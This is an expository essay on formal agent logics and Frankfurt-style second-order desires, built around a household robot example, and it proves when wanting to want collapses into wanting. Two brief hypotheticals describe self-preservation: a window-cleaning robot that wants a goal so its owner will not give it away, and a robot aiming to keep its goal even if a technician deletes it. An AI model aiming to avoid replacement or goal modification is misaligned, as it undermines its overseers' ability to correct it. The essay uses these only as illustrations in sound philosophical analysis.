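# Second-order goals in formal models of artificial agents

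## How agent logics describe beliefs and goals

An agent logic is a formal language for describing what an agent believes, aims at and intends. It has an operator for each of these attitudes and rules for what follows from what. Computer scientists and philosophers have built such logics since the late 1980s, partly to specify how artificial agents should behave and partly to approximate a theory of human action. The operators apply to any formula, including one that contains an operator, so these logics can also describe an agent whose goal is to have a goal. A household robot whose goal is a clean kitchen has a first-order goal, one whose content mentions no goal. A robot whose goal is to have that goal has a second-order goal. Whether having the second goal differs from having the first depends on how "goal" is defined in the logic.

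Most agent logics start from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the states it would like to see, and intentions are desires it has committed to. Bratman held that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. As *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes his theory, an intention controls conduct, whereas a desire only influences it. An intention also resists reconsideration, because an agent with limited time cannot work out its best plan afresh at every moment. It steers later planning too, so someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam tomorrow stops looking at train times. A robot may desire both a clean kitchen and a full battery, but once it commits to cleaning first, it plans its charging around the cleaning. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe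 beliefs, desires and intentions as a system's information, motivational and deliberative states, terms that suit a machine. "The robot believes" is shorthand for a condition on a mathematical model and does not imply that the robot has an inner life.

Two formal versions of Bratman's account of intention set the pattern for later ones. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define intention in terms of belief, goal, time and action. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treat intention as primitive and give it its own operator, which is closer to what Bratman wanted. According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), the BDI logics that followed also treated intention as primitive.

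### Possible worlds

A possible world is one complete way things might be, including what happens from now on. Suppose the robot is on its charger in the hall. It saw this morning that the kitchen was dirty, and it can hear rain. The owner has since mopped the kitchen, but the robot has not noticed. Let p stand for "the kitchen is clean". Four worlds are enough to model this example, and it rains in all of them.

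| World | Kitchen now | What happens next | Status for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | dirty | the robot mops and sees the clean floor | possible, selected |
| w2 | dirty | the owner mops; the robot stays in the hall and never finds out | possible, selected |
| w3 | dirty | nobody mops and the kitchen stays dirty | possible, not selected |
| w4 | clean | the robot goes in and finds it clean | the actual world, which the robot rules out |

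An accessibility relation is a set of arrows between worlds. The belief arrows from w4 lead to w1, w2 and w3, the worlds that fit what the robot believes. The goal arrows lead to w1 and w2, the worlds it has selected. The truth conditions all have one form:

- BEL φ is true at a world if φ is true in every world that the belief arrows reach from there.
- GOAL φ is true at a world if φ is true in every world that the goal arrows reach from there.
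- INTEND φ is true at a world if φ is true in every world that the intention arrows reach from there.

At w4, BEL ¬p is true, and the robot is mistaken. It has no belief either way about whether the kitchen will become clean, because this happens in only one of w1 and w3. It has the goal that the kitchen become clean, because this happens in both selected worlds. It does not have the goal of doing the mopping itself, because the owner mops in w2. It also does not have the goal of *not* mopping, since ¬GOAL φ is a much weaker condition than GOAL ¬φ. If a single intention arrow runs from w4 to w1, the robot intends to mop. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the arrows depend on the moment as well as the world, so an agent can believe or want one thing at noon and another at three.

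The operator that I have no need to rename goes by several names in the literature.

Cohen and Levesque call the operator for goals GOAL, though their title uses the word "choice". Creel, Menzel and Ioerger call it CHOOSE in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007) and describe the change as "logically insignificant". Meyer and colleagues call it Pref, for preference. Whatever its name, the operator covers less than desire does, because desires may conflict with one another and goals are the desires an agent has picked out as a consistent set.

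*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) criticizes logicians for adding a new relation for each new operator, because an "intends" relation without properties of its own is no different from any other relation and has no connection with plans or abilities. The criticism is fair when applied to the truth conditions above, which are identical for all three attitudes, so the differences between the attitudes have to come from the axioms.

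### The axioms K, D, 4 and 5

An axiom is a formula that is true at every world of every model of the logic. K holds automatically, and each of the other axioms below corresponds to a condition on the arrows.

| Axiom | For belief | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | BEL(φ → ψ) → (BEL φ → BEL ψ) | the agent believes what follows from its beliefs by a conditional it also believes | none |
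| D | BEL φ → ¬BEL ¬φ | beliefs do not contradict one another | at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | BEL φ → BEL BEL φ | the agent believes that it has the beliefs it has | if arrows run from w to u and from u to v, one runs from w to v |
| 5 | ¬BEL φ → BEL ¬BEL φ | the agent believes that it lacks the beliefs it lacks | if arrows run from w to u and from w to v, one runs from u to v |

Axiom 5 shows how the correspondence works. Suppose the robot does not believe φ at w. Then some arrow leads from w to a world v where φ is false. For any world u that the robot thinks possible at w, the condition guarantees an arrow from u to v, so the robot does not believe φ at u either. Since this holds for every such u, the robot believes at w that it does not believe φ. In the kitchen model, all the conditions hold if the belief arrows from each of the four worlds lead to w1, w2 and w3.

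Logicians call this set of axioms KD45, and it is the usual logic of belief. It omits the principle that whatever the agent believes is true, so the robot can be wrong about the kitchen. It also makes stacked beliefs redundant, because BEL BEL φ is equivalent to BEL φ. BEL φ implies BEL BEL φ by axiom 4. Conversely, if BEL BEL φ held without BEL φ, axiom 5 would give BEL ¬BEL φ, and D rules out believing both BEL φ and ¬BEL φ.

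Authors agree less about goals than about beliefs. Rao and Georgeff adopt axioms K and D for GOAL, and Cohen and Levesque's goals obey the same two. In *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) add axioms 4 and 5, which put one goal operator inside another, and assume that agents have correct beliefs about their own goals.

In all these systems, every logical truth is a goal, because it holds in every world and therefore in every selected world. The robot thus has the goal that the kitchen be clean or not clean. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this problem and mention that it can be remedied by giving up K and the rule that every logical truth is a goal. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It keeps the arrows for belief but gives preference and intention a neighbourhood semantics, in which each world comes with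 a list of sets of worlds. An agent prefers φ when the set of worlds where φ is true is on the list. The agent can therefore prefer "clean and quiet" without preferring "clean", since the list can contain the set for the first without the set for the second.

### Time, realism and strong realism

Goals mostly concern the future, so the logics need operators for time. F φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds now or at some later moment. G φ ("always φ") is true if φ holds now and at every later moment, so it is equivalent to ¬F¬φ. At w1, F p is true, but G p is false because the kitchen is still dirty.

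The logics also need a link between goals and beliefs. Otherwise, the robot could have the goal of a clean kitchen while certain that the kitchen will stay dirty forever. Cohen and Levesque use a condition called realism, which requires every goal world to be a belief world, so the agent chooses only among futures it thinks possible. In symbols, this is BEL φ → GOAL φ. If the robot believes G ¬p, it also has the goal G ¬p, and by axiom D it cannot have the goal F p.

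This excludes hopeless goals, but it also turns the agent's beliefs into goals. It rains in w1, w2 and w3, so the robot believes that it is raining and therefore has rain as a goal. For another example, let q stand for "the kitchen floor is wet". Suppose the robot is sure that mopping is the only way to get the kitchen clean and that mopping always wets the floor. Both selected worlds then contain a wet floor, and GOAL F q is true. "Goal" here means any feature shared by every future the agent has selected, whether welcome or not. Cohen and Levesque deal with the unwanted features later, in their definition of intention. Meyer and colleagues point out that an agent in Cohen and Levesque's logic can intend φ and believe that φ implies ψ without intending ψ.

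Rao and Georgeff address the problem at the level of goals by changing what a world is. Each of their worlds is a tree, with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has options. A formula is *optional* if it is true along at least one branch from the present moment and *inevitable* if it is true along all of them. Strong realism requires every belief world to contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches removed. Suppose every goal world has a branch on which the kitchen gets clean. Each belief world contains a goal world, so it has such a branch too. Hence GOAL(optional F p) → BEL(optional F p), which means that the agent believes its goal is attainable but need not believe that it will attain it.

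Under strong realism, the robot can have a clean kitchen as a goal without having a wet floor as a goal. Suppose it has one belief world, b, with two branches. On the first, somebody mops, and the kitchen becomes clean and wet. On the second, nobody mops, and it stays dirty and dry. The robot has two goal worlds: g1, which is b without the second branch, and g2, in which the kitchen becomes clean and the floor stays dry. Strong realism holds because b contains g1. The kitchen becomes clean in both goal worlds, so that is a goal, but the floor stays dry in g2, so a wet floor is not. Under realism, g2 could not be a goal world because the robot does not think it possible.

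Strong realism requires a goal world inside every belief world, but it allows goal worlds that lie outside every belief world. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a patient who wants a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt, but does not have pain as a goal. Their proof shows only that such a patient is possible in the logic. If g1 were the robot's only goal world, the wet floor would again be a goal. Avoiding this result also depends on letting the robot select a world that it believes cannot come about, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that goals are choices among options the agent believes are possible.

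Meyer and colleagues credit Sadek with a weaker condition, that at least one goal world is also a belief world. Under this condition, an agent cannot believe φ while having ¬φ as a goal, but its beliefs need not all be goals. Meyer and colleagues also use the name "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition in one passage, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which condition an author means.

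### Achievement goals and their relatives

GOAL F p is not yet the goal of getting the kitchen clean, because F covers the present: a robot that believes the kitchen is spotless satisfies GOAL F p under realism. An achievement goal needs a further clause to the effect that there is something left to achieve. In the simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give, Cohen and Levesque's definition is

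AGOAL φ = GOAL F φ ∧ BEL ¬φ.

The agent has selected futures in which φ comes about, and it believes that φ is false now. The original uses "later" instead of F, where "later φ" means that φ is false now and eventually true. This makes no difference under realism, because if the agent believes ¬φ, then ¬φ holds in all its goal worlds, and F φ together with ¬φ is equivalent to "later φ".

Herzig and Lorini use another definition, which Meyer and colleagues trace to Herzig and Longin:

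AGOAL φ = ¬BEL φ ∧ GOAL F BEL φ.

In *C&L intention revisited*, Herzig and Longin (2004) set out to refine Cohen and Levesque's analysis. They define an agent as having the achievement goal φ when it does not yet believe φ and has selected futures in which it comes to believe φ. The definition includes the future belief because an agent should at some stage be able to drop an achievement goal, and it can only do so when it believes that it has succeeded. The older definition required the agent to believe ¬φ, so a robot that was unsure whether the kitchen was clean would not have the achievement goal of cleaning it. Herzig and Longin require only that the agent not believe φ, so that uncertainty alone does not make the robot give up the goal.

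The strongest case against the older definition is the formula p ∧ ¬BEL p, "the kitchen is clean and the robot does not believe it". Herzig and Lorini point out that an agent can have this as an achievement goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense but can never believe that it has achieved it. To believe the conjunction, the robot would have to believe p and also believe that it does not believe p. Under axiom 4, if it believes p, it also believes that it believes p. Axiom D rules out such contradictory beliefs, so the robot would pursue the goal forever.

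A less contrived case is a general who sends a message, believes that it has not arrived yet, and believes that he will never learn whether it does. The older definition allows him to have its arrival as an achievement goal, but the newer one does not. By realism, he never finds out in any of his goal worlds, so there is no goal world in which he believes that the message arrived. The newer definition may not be an improvement, because it excludes by design goals whose fulfilment the agent will never witness, and people do seem to have such goals.

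The two definitions also give different results for the robot at w4. The robot believes that the kitchen is dirty, and the kitchen becomes clean in both selected worlds, so the robot has the achievement goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense. But in w2 the robot stays in the hall and never learns that the kitchen is clean. GOAL F BEL p is therefore false, and in Herzig and Lorini's sense the robot has no achievement goal until it narrows its selection to w1.

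Taken alone, the newer formula allows a robot to aim to be deceived, since p need not come true in the selected worlds. Herzig and Lorini's rules for belief change exclude this case. They assume that the agent notices every event, and they carry its belief worlds forward one event at a time. By axiom 5, if the robot thinks a world possible, then in that world it also thinks that world possible, and this remains so after each event. So in a selected future, the robot believes p only if p is true.

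An achievement goal has an end point, whereas a maintenance goal, written GOAL G p, requires p to hold throughout, for example that the kitchen be clean and stay clean. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) describes achievement goals by the pattern "eventually φ" and maintenance goals by "always φ", and lists variants of the second. One variant has a time limit, such as keeping the kitchen clean until the guests leave. Another is reactive, G(¬φ → F φ), under which the robot waits for the kitchen to get dirty and then cleans it. The reactive goal allows the kitchen to get dirty any number of times, which the plain maintenance goal does not.

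A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until it believes either that φ holds or that it never will, or until some further condition makes the goal pointless. Cohen and Levesque define an intention, roughly, as a persistent goal that the agent expects to reach through its own action.

Herzig and Lorini do not need a separate clause for persistence. In their logic, an achievement goal survives any event that occurs in at least one of the agent's selected futures, unless the event leaves the agent believing that φ already holds. If the robot's selected futures include the doorbell ringing, the robot keeps its goal of a clean kitchen when the doorbell rings. Only an event that occurs in none of the selected futures can force the robot to revise its goals.

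## What it means to have a goal about a goal

Every goal has a satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that must hold for the agent to have what it aims at. A clean kitchen satisfies the goal of a clean kitchen, no matter who cleaned it or whether the robot knows. At w4 the owner has already mopped, so the robot has what it wants even while it sits in the hall believing that the kitchen is dirty. The goal of *wanting* a clean kitchen requires only that the robot want one, even if the floor stays dirty forever. A clean floor does not satisfy this goal if the robot does not care whether the kitchen is clean.

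If we leave out time, the content of GOAL p is p, and the content of GOAL GOAL p is GOAL p. Lee (2004) makes the same distinction for desires in a teaching handout, *Second Order Desires (Frankfurt)*. One of Lee's examples is a nineteen-year-old man who has no sexual desires, believes that other men his age have them, and wishes he had them too. Sex would not fulfill this wish, because he wishes for the desire itself. The distinction depends only on a goal's content, not on how strong the goal is, where it came from or whether the agent acts on it.

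On both definitions in the previous section, an agent has the achievement goal p only if it does not believe p. A robot that aims to have the achievement goal of a clean kitchen therefore aims at a situation in which it does not believe that the kitchen is clean. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, w4 satisfies both the goal of a clean kitchen and the goal of having that achievement goal, because the kitchen is clean but the robot mistakenly believes it is not and still aims to get it clean. But the robot could never believe that it had satisfied both goals, since it would have to believe p ∧ ¬BEL p, which axioms 4 and D rule out.

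An agent can have or lack each of the two goals, which gives four combinations.

| Wants a clean kitchen | Wants to want a clean kitchen | Case |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The robot aims at a clean kitchen and also aims at being a robot with that goal. |
| yes | no | The robot aims at a clean kitchen and has no aims concerning its own goals. |
| no | yes | A window-cleaning robot is indifferent to the kitchen. Its owner reads the robots' goal lists and will give away any robot without the kitchen on its list, and this robot wants to stay. |
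| no | no | The robot aims only at a full battery. |

Cleaning the kitchen would not help the window-cleaning robot, since the owner checks the list and not the floor. It needs the goal itself.

A robot that wants a clean kitchen without wanting to want one may have no goals about its goals, as in the table, or it may have the goal of not wanting a clean kitchen, perhaps because cleaning keeps draining its battery. The second case is written GOAL ¬GOAL p. This is also a second-order goal, and by axiom D it excludes GOAL GOAL p.

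The combinations in the table make sense in ordinary language, but a given agent logic may not allow all of them. Although p and GOAL p are different states of affairs, an axiom can make it impossible to aim at one without aiming at the other. The case for keeping all four combinations has to rest on examples of agents that fit them, and the best-known examples are of people.

### Frankfurt on wanting to want

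The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, a 1971 paper that Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. Frankfurt asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures with minds. Many animals have desires and make choices, and some seem to deliberate. People can also want to have or not have certain desires, and Frankfurt thought that no other animal could do this.

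Frankfurt uses the verb "want" very broadly. A person can want to do something without feeling anything about it, without knowing it, or while sincerely believing that they don't. They can also want both to do it and to refrain. Frankfurt uses the same broad sense for second-order desires, so a person can be wrong about those too.

Frankfurt defines a person's *will* as the desire that moves him to act, or would move him if he acted. Someone who wants to want X may simply want to have the desire for X, or he may want that desire to be his will. Frankfurt calls the desire for a particular desire to be one's will a *second-order volition*.

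Frankfurt's example of wanting to have a desire without wanting to act on it is a physician who treats narcotics addicts. The physician believes that he could help his patients more if he understood what it is like to desire the drug, so he wants to desire it himself. Frankfurt stresses that the physician wants a genuine desire, which would incline him to some extent to take the drug, and not just the sensations that go with craving. Yet he does not want to take it. He may be undivided in wanting not to, and he may arrange beforehand that he cannot get any once the craving starts. If somebody gave him the drug now, this might satisfy none of his present desires. Watson (1975) observes in *Free Agency* that the physician's wish is more specific than a wish for a desire, since he wants a desire that comes from addiction.

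To illustrate second-order volitions, Frankfurt describes a man who wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him to act. Frankfurt argues that the man must already want to concentrate, because he could not coherently want to be moved by a desire he did not have. If he ends up daydreaming, his volition is unsatisfied even though he has the desire, because the desire did not become his will.

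In a footnote, Frankfurt admits a possible exception. Suppose A admires B so much that he wants whatever moves B to move him too, without knowing what it is. A may have no desire like B's. Frankfurt calls such cases non-standard because of how A picks out the desire, and leaves open whether they are real counterexamples. *The first-person perspective and second-order desires* (2024) also argues for a necessary connection between certain second-order desires and the first-order desires they concern, based on the rational constraints that come with a person's acquaintance with himself.

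Frankfurt calls an agent without second-order volitions a *wanton*. He counts all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children as wantons. A wanton may be clever and may deliberate at length about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires leads him to act. An agent with second-order desires but no second-order volitions is also a wanton by this definition, although Frankfurt concedes that this usage is somewhat arbitrary.

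Three drug addicts can have the same irresistible craving but different attitudes toward it. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug, he can say he did so against his will. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which one prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

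Frankfurt's physician wants to want the drug but does not want it, so wanting to want something does not imply wanting it. One coherent case is enough to show this, and nothing in Frankfurt's description is contradictory or even very unusual. The converse also fails, because the wanton addict wants the drug without wanting to want it. On Frankfurt's account, the inference from the second order to the first does hold for volitions, since a person who wants his desire for the drug to prevail already has that desire. Anyone who says that wanting to want the drug implies wanting it may be thinking of such a person.

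### From desire and volition to GOAL and INTEND

Frankfurt's "desire" is a much looser notion than GOAL. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it. If GOAL represented both desires, they would violate axiom D.

This limits what the physician example can show about agent logics. In the futures he selects, he desires the drug but does not take it. Nor does he, in those futures, select futures in which he takes it, so there he has the desire to take the drug but not the goal. GOAL GOAL is therefore the wrong formula for what he wants. A logic with a separate operator DES for desire could describe him as having DES DES d without DES d, where d stands for "he takes the drug". He is a counterexample to the principle DES DES φ → DES φ, but the corresponding principle for GOAL needs its own counterexample. The window-cleaning robot is a candidate, because it aims to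 have the kitchen as a full-fledged goal but does not have that goal yet. Someone who accepts the principle for GOAL has to say that this description is incoherent, or that what the robot has is only a desire.

INTEND represents a commitment, which differs from Frankfurt's "will", the desire that actually produces an action. Frankfurt says that someone may have a settled intention to do one thing and then do another because a conflicting desire proves stronger. The formula GOAL INTEND p therefore only approximates a second-order volition. It describes a robot that aims to be committed to a clean kitchen. If the robot makes the commitment and then drives back to its charger, it has satisfied GOAL INTEND p, but it would not have satisfied a volition. The formula also lacks the implication that Frankfurt claims for volitions, because GOAL p does not follow from GOAL INTEND p under axioms K and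 D when INTEND is a primitive operator.

A second-order volition is a desire that one act *because of* a certain desire, but BEL, GOAL and INTEND don't describe causes. Hobbs and Gordon describe them in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, using ordinary first-order logic and treating states and events as objects that a formula can refer to. An agent's having a goal is one such state, so it can have causes and can itself cause another goal or an action.

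Defining trying requires treating an agent's having a goal as a state that can cause its actions. On one definition, an agent tries to achieve something when it has that thing as a goal, carries out an action that is a subgoal of it, and does so because it has this subgoal. The causal condition rules out cases such as Pat's, who wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery store where, unknown to Pat, Chris is shopping. The drive helps bring about the meeting, but Pat was not trying to meet Chris by driving there. The same predicates can express Frankfurt's distinction between second-order desires and second-order volitions. A robot has a second-order desire if its goal is to have a clean kitchen as a goal. It has a second-order volition if its goal is for having the clean-kitchen goal to cause it to clean.

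### Objections from Watson and Harman

Frankfurt wanted second-order volitions to explain why the unwilling addict's desire to refrain is more truly his own than his craving. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson doubts that they can, arguing that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding one to a conflict doesn't give any of the competing desires a special standing. An agent might be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. The same problem arises for third-order desires and those of any higher order.

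Frankfurt anticipated the regress in the 1971 paper and replied that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his first-order desires. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work has thereby decided that no further question remains about whether he wants to want this. Watson finds this arbitrary, because "decisive" seems to mean only that the person refuses to move to a higher order. He adds that if decisive commitment is the explanation, people might as well commit themselves directly to courses of action, which would make the higher orders superfluous. Piper takes the charge of arbitrariness further, arguing that a person cannot simply decide whether a question remains to be asked. If a matter is unresolved, a discerning observer will still have questions about it, however decisive the agent has been.

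Watson's own proposal distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing anything good in doing so. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without valuing the injury. Watson thinks people usually first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only then, for the same reasons, want the corresponding desire to prevail. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to win because he judges abstinence to be better. Watson says explicitly that his distinction concerns a want's source and its role among the agent's other wants, and cannot be determined from what the want is for, whereas Frankfurt's distinction does concern what the want is for.

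Defenders of the hierarchy have developed two kinds of account, which *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) labels structural and procedural. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, look for authority in how a person's attitudes fit together. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles hold that having the will one wants means identifying *wholeheartedly* with some of one's higher-order attitudes. Procedural accounts, such as those of Dworkin, Christman and Mele, look instead at how the person acquired the attitudes. They better handle a case that Watson raises in his introduction to *Free Will*, where the citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly, even though their society installed them. *Disputing Autonomy* finds difficulties in both approaches.

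Watson's objection seems right about authority. Wholeheartedness may well explain why a desire counts as a person's own, but if so, the desire's order does not explain it. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, also denies that order is decisive. He starts with a heroin addict who wishes she did not crave the drug. Many people regard her craving as no part of her true self.

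Watson's objection rules out the assumption that a robot's goal about its goals should automatically override the goals it is about. It does not show that second-order desires don't exist or that they are just first-order desires, and Watson himself accepts that practical judgments give rise to second-order volitions. The objection also does not affect a definition by satisfaction conditions, because that definition gives second-order goals no authority.

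The philosopher Gilbert Harman's theory of intention raises a different difficulty. In his paper *Practical Reasoning*, Harman argued that an intention to do something is an intention that one will do it because of that very intention. John Searle has defended a similar view. If they are right, every intention refers to itself, and any agent that intends anything already has an attitude about one of its own attitudes. Frankfurt's wanton is supposed to have no second-order volitions, but he can deliberate about how to get what he wants, so he presumably forms intentions, and each would contain something very like a second-order volition.

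One reply is that intentions do not have such elaborate contents. Someone who intends to clean the stove does not normally also intend that his intentions keep control of his behaviour. They have to keep control for him to clean the stove, but a condition for success need not be part of what he intends.

A second reply accepts Harman's thesis and compares what satisfies an intention with what satisfies a goal about a goal. On his theory, the robot satisfies its intention to clean the kitchen only if it cleans the kitchen because of that intention. If the kitchen stays dirty, the intention is unsatisfied, but this makes no difference to whether the goal of having a goal is satisfied. A self-referring intention also cannot exist before the intention it refers to, because they are the same intention, whereas the window-cleaning robot aims to have a goal that it does not have.

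Harman's thesis comes closer to second-order volitions, which also require that the desire already exist and that it produce the action. But the unwilling addict shows that the two still differ. When he gives in and sets out to buy the drug, he intends to buy it, and on Harman's theory he also intends that this very intention lead him to buy it. Yet he still does not want his craving to move him to act. If intentions refer to themselves, they all do, so self-reference cannot show whether an addict wants his craving to move him.

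### Goals that resemble second-order goals

People sometimes say "a goal for a goal" when they mean a subgoal. In Hobbs and Gordon's theory, an agent that has a goal will normally also want whatever it believes would cause that goal. Somebody who wants the light on will want to flip the switch. The rule has exceptions, because there may be many ways to reach the goal and the agent need not want all of them. If a robot fills a bucket in order to mop, its subgoal is a full bucket. This is a first-order goal because its content doesn't include a goal.

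A second-order goal can still be a subgoal, because whether a goal is a subgoal depends on why the agent has it and not on what it is about. The physician wants to have a craving because he expects it to help him treat his patients, and the window-cleaning robot wants the kitchen on its list because it wants to stay.

*theorizing about desire* (2008), a blog post, suggests that things wanted only as means are not really desired. A prisoner who wants a hacksaw in order to escape is not consoled by getting it if he stays in prison, and he is not frustrated by lacking it if he escapes anyway. The post concludes that only ultimate desires are philosophically interesting. By that standard the physician does not really want the craving, so Frankfurt's main example of a second-order desire without a volition is not a second-order desire at all. This seems too strict for agents that plan. The prisoner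 has to look for a hacksaw before he can use one, and a description of his goals that left it out would not explain his search. But the post's point about frustration does apply to instrumental second-order goals, since the physician would have no reason to regret the missing craving if he learned to understand his patients in some other way.

A second-order goal also doesn't have to be a high-priority goal. Priority determines which of two goals an agent pursues when it cannot pursue both. If the robot always charges before it cleans, charging has higher priority, but both goals are first-order. A second-order goal may have very low priority. The robot may want to want a clean kitchen and still do nothing about it as long as there are windows to clean. Watson's objection applies to anyone who confuses order with priority, since putting one goal inside another does not rank them. An agent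 could also rank its own preferences, which matters mainly in models of agents that can change themselves.

The goal of keeping a goal is a second-order goal. Frankfurt (2005) observes that people who reflect on themselves may want to stay the sort of person they are or may want to be different. The willing addict wants to stay the same. Watson gives another example in *Free Agency*. Most people would be uneasy about swallowing tasteless capsules that nourished them and permanently removed their hunger. They value eating when they are hungry, and they would also regard losing the hunger itself as a loss.

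The goal of always having the goal of a clean kitchen is written GOAL G GOAL F p. It differs from the maintenance goal GOAL G p, which is about the kitchen staying clean and not about what the robot wants. It also differs from a persistent goal. A robot with a persistent goal of a clean kitchen does not drop the goal early, but this is a fact about how its goals change over time, and the robot need not aim at it. The robot's selected futures may include one in which a technician deletes the goal tonight and the owner cleans the kitchen tomorrow. That future is compatible with GOAL F p because the kitchen gets cleaned, but not with GOAL G GOAL F p because the robot loses the goal.

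If the goal that the robot wants to keep is an achievement goal, it can keep it forever only by never coming to believe that the kitchen is clean. Watson notes that one may get rid of a desire by satisfying it or by eliminating it in some other way, such as with tranquilizers or cold showers. A robot that wants to get rid of its achievement goal can simply clean the kitchen, because it no longer has the goal once it believes that the kitchen is clean.

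Goals about beliefs also put one attitude inside another. If p means that the kitchen is clean, GOAL BEL p is the goal of believing that the kitchen is clean, and even a false belief satisfies it. Hobbs and Gordon similarly define a *knowledge goal* as the goal of knowing something, and say such goals are important because most actions require knowledge. Herzig and Lorini's achievement goals also have a belief in their content. All of these are first-order goals, since the agent aims at a belief or knowledge about the world.

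The case is less clear when the belief is about a goal. A robot might have the goal of *believing* that it wants a clean kitchen, written GOAL BEL GOAL p. Under introspection, BEL GOAL p is equivalent to GOAL p, so this goal is equivalent to GOAL GOAL p. Without introspection, the robot could achieve it by deceiving itself about what it wants. Frankfurt allows that people can be wrong about what they want. Hobbs and Gordon hold that an agent that believes it has a goal usually, but not always, has it. They also allow an agent to have a goal without knowing it.

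Second-order goals, as the term is used here, are goals about the agent's own goals, so a goal about someone else's goals does not count. If a robot wants its owner to want a clean kitchen, it achieves that goal once the owner wants one, even if the robot itself does not care whether the kitchen is clean.

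## Assumptions that make wanting to want the same as wanting

In some agent logics, a robot has the goal of wanting a clean kitchen exactly when it wants a clean kitchen. GOAL GOAL φ ↔ GOAL φ is a theorem of these logics, so one can replace the nested formula with the simpler one wherever it occurs. An equivalence that eliminates nesting is called a *collapse*. This one makes two of the four combinations in the previous section contradictory: the robot that wants a clean kitchen without wanting to want one, and the window-cleaning robot, which wants to have a goal it lacks.

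Three assumptions are enough to prove the collapse:

- realism: BEL φ → GOAL φ
- introspection of goals, which has a positive half, GOAL φ → BEL GOAL φ, and a negative half, ¬GOAL φ → BEL ¬GOAL φ
- consistency, which is axiom D for goals: GOAL φ → ¬GOAL ¬φ

Herzig and Lorini adopt all of these for their goal operator, which they call Choice, but they do not derive the collapse from them.

### The proof

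An agent that has a goal also has the goal of having it:

1. GOAL φ (assumption)
2. BEL GOAL φ (from 1, by positive introspection)
3. GOAL GOAL φ (from 2, by realism)

For the converse, it is easiest to start with an agent that lacks the goal:

1. ¬GOAL φ (assumption)
2. BEL ¬GOAL φ (from 1, by negative introspection)
3. GOAL ¬GOAL φ (from 2, by realism)
4. ¬GOAL GOAL φ (from 3, by consistency)

So an agent without the goal φ also lacks the goal of having it, and GOAL GOAL φ therefore implies GOAL φ. The window-cleaning robot, for instance, does not have the kitchen as a goal and believes that it doesn't. By realism, what it believes is also a goal, so it has the goal of *not* having the kitchen as a goal. Consistency then prevents it from also having the goal of having the kitchen as a goal.

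Line 3 of the second derivation is itself odd, because it implies that a robot with no interest in the neighbour's garage has the goal of having no such interest. The converse is also provable, so GOAL ¬GOAL φ is equivalent to ¬GOAL φ. This equivalence also rules out the robot that wants a clean kitchen but, because cleaning drains its battery, wants to stop wanting one.

Realism helps explain these results. Suppose the agent has an opinion on a statement ψ. If it believes ψ, it has the goal ψ. If it believes ¬ψ, it has the goal ¬ψ and so, by consistency, lacks the goal ψ. Having ψ as a goal is therefore equivalent to believing ψ. At w4, for instance, the dirty kitchen is a "goal" of the robot's in the same sense as the rain. By introspection, the agent also has a correct opinion about whether it has a given goal. GOAL GOAL φ is therefore equivalent to BEL GOAL φ, which is equivalent to GOAL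 φ, so the outer GOAL expresses a belief about the agent's present state rather than an aspiration.

The two halves of the proof use different premises, so giving one up does not always undo both.

| Change to the premises | Does GOAL φ imply GOAL GOAL φ? | Does GOAL GOAL φ imply GOAL φ? |
|---|---|---|
| no realism | no | no |
| Sadek's weaker condition in place of realism | no | yes |
| no positive introspection | no | yes |
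| no negative introspection | yes | no |
| no consistency, but K holds for goals | yes | yes |
| neither consistency nor K for goals | yes | no |

### The model and longer strings

In the kitchen model, the goal arrows from w4 lead to w1 and w2. The goal arrows from w1, w2 and w3 represent the robot's goals in those worlds, and introspection determines where they lead. Positive introspection corresponds to the condition that if a belief arrow runs from w to u and a goal arrow runs from u to v, then a goal arrow runs from w to v. Negative introspection corresponds to the condition that if a belief arrow runs from w to u and a goal arrow runs from w to v, then a goal arrow runs from u to v. Together, these conditions mean that the goal arrows from w lead to the same worlds as the goal arrows from any world the agent thinks possible in w.

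The goal arrows from w1, w2 and w3 must therefore also lead to w1 and w2. GOAL F p is true at w4 exactly when the kitchen becomes clean in both w1 and w2. GOAL GOAL F p requires following the goal arrows again from w1 and w2, but they lead back to the same two worlds, so the condition is the same. Following more arrows never leads to a new world, because all the selected worlds have the same goal worlds.

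Longer strings of GOAL operators reduce in the same way. Substituting GOAL φ for φ in GOAL GOAL φ ↔ GOAL φ gives GOAL GOAL GOAL φ ↔ GOAL GOAL φ, and the right-hand side is equivalent to GOAL φ. Repeating the substitution removes each further GOAL. Strings with negations also reduce. For example, GOAL ¬GOAL ¬GOAL φ is equivalent to ¬GOAL ¬GOAL φ, which is equivalent to GOAL φ.

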